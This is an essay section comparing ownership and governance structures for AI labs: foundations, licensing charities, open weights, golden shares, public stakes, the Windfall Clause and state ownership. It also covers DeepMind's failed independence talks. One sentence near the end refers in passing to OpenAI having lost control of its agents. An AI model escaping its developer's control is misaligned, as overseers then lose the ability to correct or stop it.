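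The foundation-owned firms borrowed less, with owners' capital paying for 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other firms. They also lasted longer, with an estimated 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. Part of that gap is misleading, because founders often set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so firms that failed young never got one. But the gap remains among firms that reached 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

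An owner that nobody can replace might tolerate bad managers. In the Danish data, foundation-owned firms lost fewer executives than other firms in normal years, allowing for the number they employed, but slightly more after a loss-making year.

Thomsen and colleagues do not claim that foundations made these firms patient. A founder who already runs a company for the long term may be more likely to leave it to a foundation. They also did not test whether patience led to better financial results. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), they disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the project. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, but the foundations had an interest in the findings.

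Two of their findings make foundation ownership look less suitable for a frontier AI lab. They think it works best for companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Foundation-owned firms with at least 100 employees also scored slightly lower on long-term investment than other firms of that size, although they scored higher on long-termism overall. A lab could raise more capital by selling investors shares with few votes while its foundation keeps high-vote shares, as at Novo Nordisk, but only if investors will buy shares that give them little power.

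The foundations' aims are a bigger obstacle. Thomsen and colleagues define an industrial foundation as one whose most important goal is to preserve a business. Such a foundation would find it very hard to honour the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and start helping it. Even if the foundation were willing to wait 20 years for a profit, it might refuse to halt a dangerous project that the company's survival depended on.

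American law also limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. The OpenAI Foundation avoids this limit only because it counts as a public charity.

### A charity that keeps title and sells licences

A charity could keep ownership of its technology, as OpenAI once told the IRS it would, and still work with investors by licensing the technology to a company for a few years at a time. Universities already license inventions. Stanford owned the patent on PageRank, the method behind Google's first search engine, and licensed it to Google in return for 1.8 million shares, which it later sold for $336 million.

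Suppose the charity that created Heron had kept the weights and licensed them to the company for two years in return for 15% of revenue. On revenue of $1 billion, the charity would receive $150 million a year even if the company made no profit. As a shareholder, it received $60 million. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could not sell the weights, because the company had never owned them. The charity could refuse to renew the licence, and it could reserve a right to suspend it immediately for safety reasons.

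Deciding who owns later versions is the main difficulty. Stanford's patent did not give the university ownership of what Google's engineers invented later. If Heron's company owned its improvements, the charity would soon own only an obsolete model. The licence could instead require the company to transfer ownership of every new version to the charity, but then investors would have to recover their money before the licence ended.

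Suppose a new version costs $600 million to train and earns $400 million a year after running costs. The charity takes its $150 million a year, which leaves the company $250 million. Investors would lose $100 million with a two-year licence and make $150 million with a three-year one. A shorter term gives the charity more frequent chances to say no, but it may leave nobody willing to pay for the next model.

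The strength of the charity's threat not to renew also depends on its alternatives. If it has neither engineers and computers of its own nor a second company ready to take over, refusing to renew would end its income and take a useful model away from the public. A lab in this position could gradually become dependent on the company, as happened to the OpenAI nonprofit, which was weakened after 2019 when the business had all the staff.

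### Publishing the weights

A nonprofit can avoid choosing a licensee by letting everyone have the technology, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, established it in Seattle a year before OpenAI began and with a similar aim, according to Newsday. When Ai2 released *Olmo 3*, a family of language models, in November 2025, it published the weights and the whole process of making the models, so that outsiders could trace results back to the training data. Ai2 reports that researchers have used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge that might have stayed hidden in a closed model.

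Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive ownership because a lab's main legal protection for them is secrecy. Once anyone can download the file, the lab can no longer charge for access to it or choose who uses it. Licence terms bind only people who accept them, and copyright in weights is doubtful. The lab is left mostly with its name and its staff's ability to make another model.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that "there is no 'undo' function" if serious harm follows. Users can remove the safeguards, train the model to do new and dangerous things, and ignore later corrections. Those who want to misuse a flaw have a reason to keep the uncorrected version. If Heron's charity had published the weights before discovering that the model helped burglars, it could delete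 its own copy and release a better one, but it could not make anyone else switch. If a single cloud provider had the only other copy, the charity could at least ask that provider to switch.

Defenders of open release argue that it lets outsiders check models, speeds up research and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has served ordinary software well, because the people who find a bug can usually fix it. They expect less of this benefit with highly capable AI, whose flaws are harder to find and repair. They conclude that some models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that labs should consider releasing them in stages or giving researchers and auditors supervised access.

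Under a supervised system, the lab can still withdraw access, so the question of who should control the lab remains. The case for publishing is much stronger for models that could do little harm, which probably include Ai2's latest ones. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, consists of five small language models, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 published copies saved throughout training, along with code and logs, so that researchers can watch abilities develop.

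Ai2 has had a difficult year, however. GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026, when the institute had about 200 staff, and that the board made Peter Clark, a founding member, interim head while it looked for a successor. Clark was still in that post in May, when Ai2 (2026) published an interview in which he recommitted the institute to open science. Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two prominent researchers, according to GeekWire. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, led the Olmo models and a $152 million project with Nvidia and the National Science Foundation. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* describes the hiring as part of Microsoft's effort to depend less on OpenAI.

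Microsoft could not take Olmo away from the public by hiring its makers, because the public already had it, but hiring them could make the next Olmo harder to build. Ai2 pays for its work with gifts and grants, which are small compared with what frontier labs spend. OpenAI spent $152 million in less than two days in 2025. Some of Ai2's money comes from large companies. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool.

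### Golden shares

A golden share carries a veto over certain decisions and usually little or no claim to profits. A purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named people, could hold the golden share in an AI lab. The company would still own the models and could sell ordinary shares to finance them. The trust could block a sale of the weights, a change of mission or an unsafe release. OpenAI's Class N stock and the share held by Anthropic's trust also let their holders choose directors.

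The outdoor clothing company Patagonia has separated voting control from profit. In 2022 its founder's family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the company's stock, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to a nonprofit that spends its dividends on protecting the environment. If Heron had this structure and a safety delay cost it $100 million in profit, the trust that voted on the delay would lose nothing, and the nonprofit that lost the money would have no vote. This removes the conflict that the OpenAI Foundation faces as both a controller and a large shareholder. But Patagonia was a profitable family business with no outside investors, and its owners could afford to give it away.

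Governments hold golden shares too. In June 2025 the US government received one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Officials reportedly used it that September to stop US Steel from ending production at a plant in Illinois. They may have been right to protect the jobs, but the official reason for reviewing the purchase was national security. A president with a similar share in an AI lab could use it to hold back a dangerous model, or to get favours from the lab before an election.

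A veto also can only block proposals, so it cannot make a lab spend more on safety research. The holder needs its own experts and a right to information, since a lab is unlikely to say when a release should be vetoed.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Creating a golden share requires the consent of the company's existing owners, so founders have more bargaining power before they sell. DeepMind's founders sold their London lab to Google in 2014. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) describes how the lab's senior managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like those of nonprofit groups. They feared that a single company would end up controlling powerful AI. Public accounts of the talks do not specify who would have owned the research, but Google would presumably have had to keep paying for it.

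Google ended the talks in 2021. It had reportedly told DeepMind that the idea made no sense after all the money Google had put into the lab. It also saw AI as central to its own future. Both reasons are understandable from a shareholder's point of view. Google already owned the lab, and DeepMind had no independent income to buy itself out. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but they would have needed another backer willing to accept the terms Google had refused.

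The lab has since become more closely tied to its parent. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023. According to DeepMind's accounts for 2024, the London company does specialist research for other companies in the group and relies on them for talent. In August 2026 the co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily control, reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between the lab and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Even if that is true, the autonomy depends on Google's continued agreement, which is what the founders had wanted to change.

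### Public shareholdings and wealth funds

A government can also hold ordinary shares in a lab, while the company keeps title to its technology and most of the control. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mainly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. OpenAI later suggested that AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity, which would extend this idea to the labs.

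At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in December 2026, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. A public wealth fund could keep the shares and pay out part of their value every year, as Alaska does with a fund built on oil revenue. If it paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $7 annually. A fund with shares in every leading lab would pay more, and the payments could become substantial if AI companies earned a large part of the country's income. Until then, such a fund is better understood as insurance against that outcome than as income support.

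OpenAI does not pay dividends, so a public fund that owned shares in it would have to sell some of them to pay citizens. Public ownership also gives the state a reason to favour the companies it is supposed to regulate. If officials required a safety test that reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. A national fund would also pay only citizens of its country, while OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone.

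### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Title and control would not change, and the company could raise money as usual.

Suppose a lab pledges 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the pledge would apply only to profit above $1.2 trillion. A lab that made $100 billion in a year, as only a few companies ever have, would give away nothing, while one that made $2 trillion would give away $160 billion and keep $1.84 trillion.

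The pledge is attractive to companies because it costs them nothing until they can easily afford it, and investors are unlikely to leave over giving up profits they don't expect. But it would be hardest to enforce when payment came due, since the company would then be one of the richest organizations in history. It could spend its revenue on more computers so that it reported little profit, or move the business to an affiliate that had never signed.

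OpenAI's profit caps resembled a windfall pledge but were a much stronger promise. Even so, the charity, whose directors also oversaw the company, agreed to give them up. A windfall pledge would therefore need a recipient that could sue the company and had no reason to accept less than it was promised.

### Collective and state ownership

Some critics think changing the owners of individual labs would achieve little. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that an economy built around endless growth will produce AI that serves growth at the expense of people and the environment. They would treat AI as a commons, a resource that a community governs together, and would favour tools that help people over agents that act for themselves. Their argument helps explain why labs with different structures compete in similar ways.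 It is less clear how a community could govern one set of weights. Hansmann thinks owners with different interests struggle to make decisions together, and a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users who want different things.

A state is better able to act as a single owner. It could own the models, fund them through taxes and put any profits into the public budget. Several states could also share a lab, as European governments do with the physics laboratory CERN. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, roughly 20 times CERN's yearly budget. That is a lot for a scientific project, but large governments could easily afford it.

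*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for new kinds of public and nonprofit AI development and a wider distribution of the gains. Aguirre wants governments to limit computing power first, so that nobody builds autonomous AI that surpasses humans in all areas. His account of the race to build AGI suggests why public ownership without such limits might make things worse. He writes that nations privately see AGI as a possible revolution in military affairs and fear that rivals will get it first. A government with that fear might take risks that a company would avoid.

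State ownership also removes an outside check on the lab. When OpenAI lost control of its agents, California's attorney general could sue the company and demand its records. If California had owned the lab, the state's lawyers might have been defending it.

### The forms compared

| Form | Title | Control | Cash flow | Finance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-owning foundation | The company | The foundation, through its votes | The foundation and other shareholders | Profits and sales of low-vote shares | It runs short of capital, or protects the company at the public's expense |
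| Charity that licenses its technology | The charity | The charity, through the licence terms | Royalties to the charity; the rest to the company | The licensee's investors | Short licences deter investors; the charity's models become obsolete |
| Open release | The publisher, but without exclusive use | Each user | Whoever builds products with the model | Gifts and grants | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model; richer labs hire the staff |
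| Golden share | The company | Ordinary directors, subject to the holder's veto | Shareholders | Sales of ordinary shares | The holder lacks information or uses the veto for other ends |
| Public stake or wealth fund | The company | Mostly the company's directors | The public, in proportion to its shares | Private investors, sometimes with public money | The state favours companies whose shares it owns |
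| Windfall Clause | The company | The company's directors | Shareholders, then partly the public above a very high profit | Private investors | The company avoids or renegotiates its pledge |
| User cooperative or commons | The members together | The members or people they elect | The members | Fees and members' contributions | Members cannot agree or raise enough money |
| State ownership | One or more governments | Ministers or a public board | The public budget | Taxes | Governments race each other, and the owner also enforces the rules |
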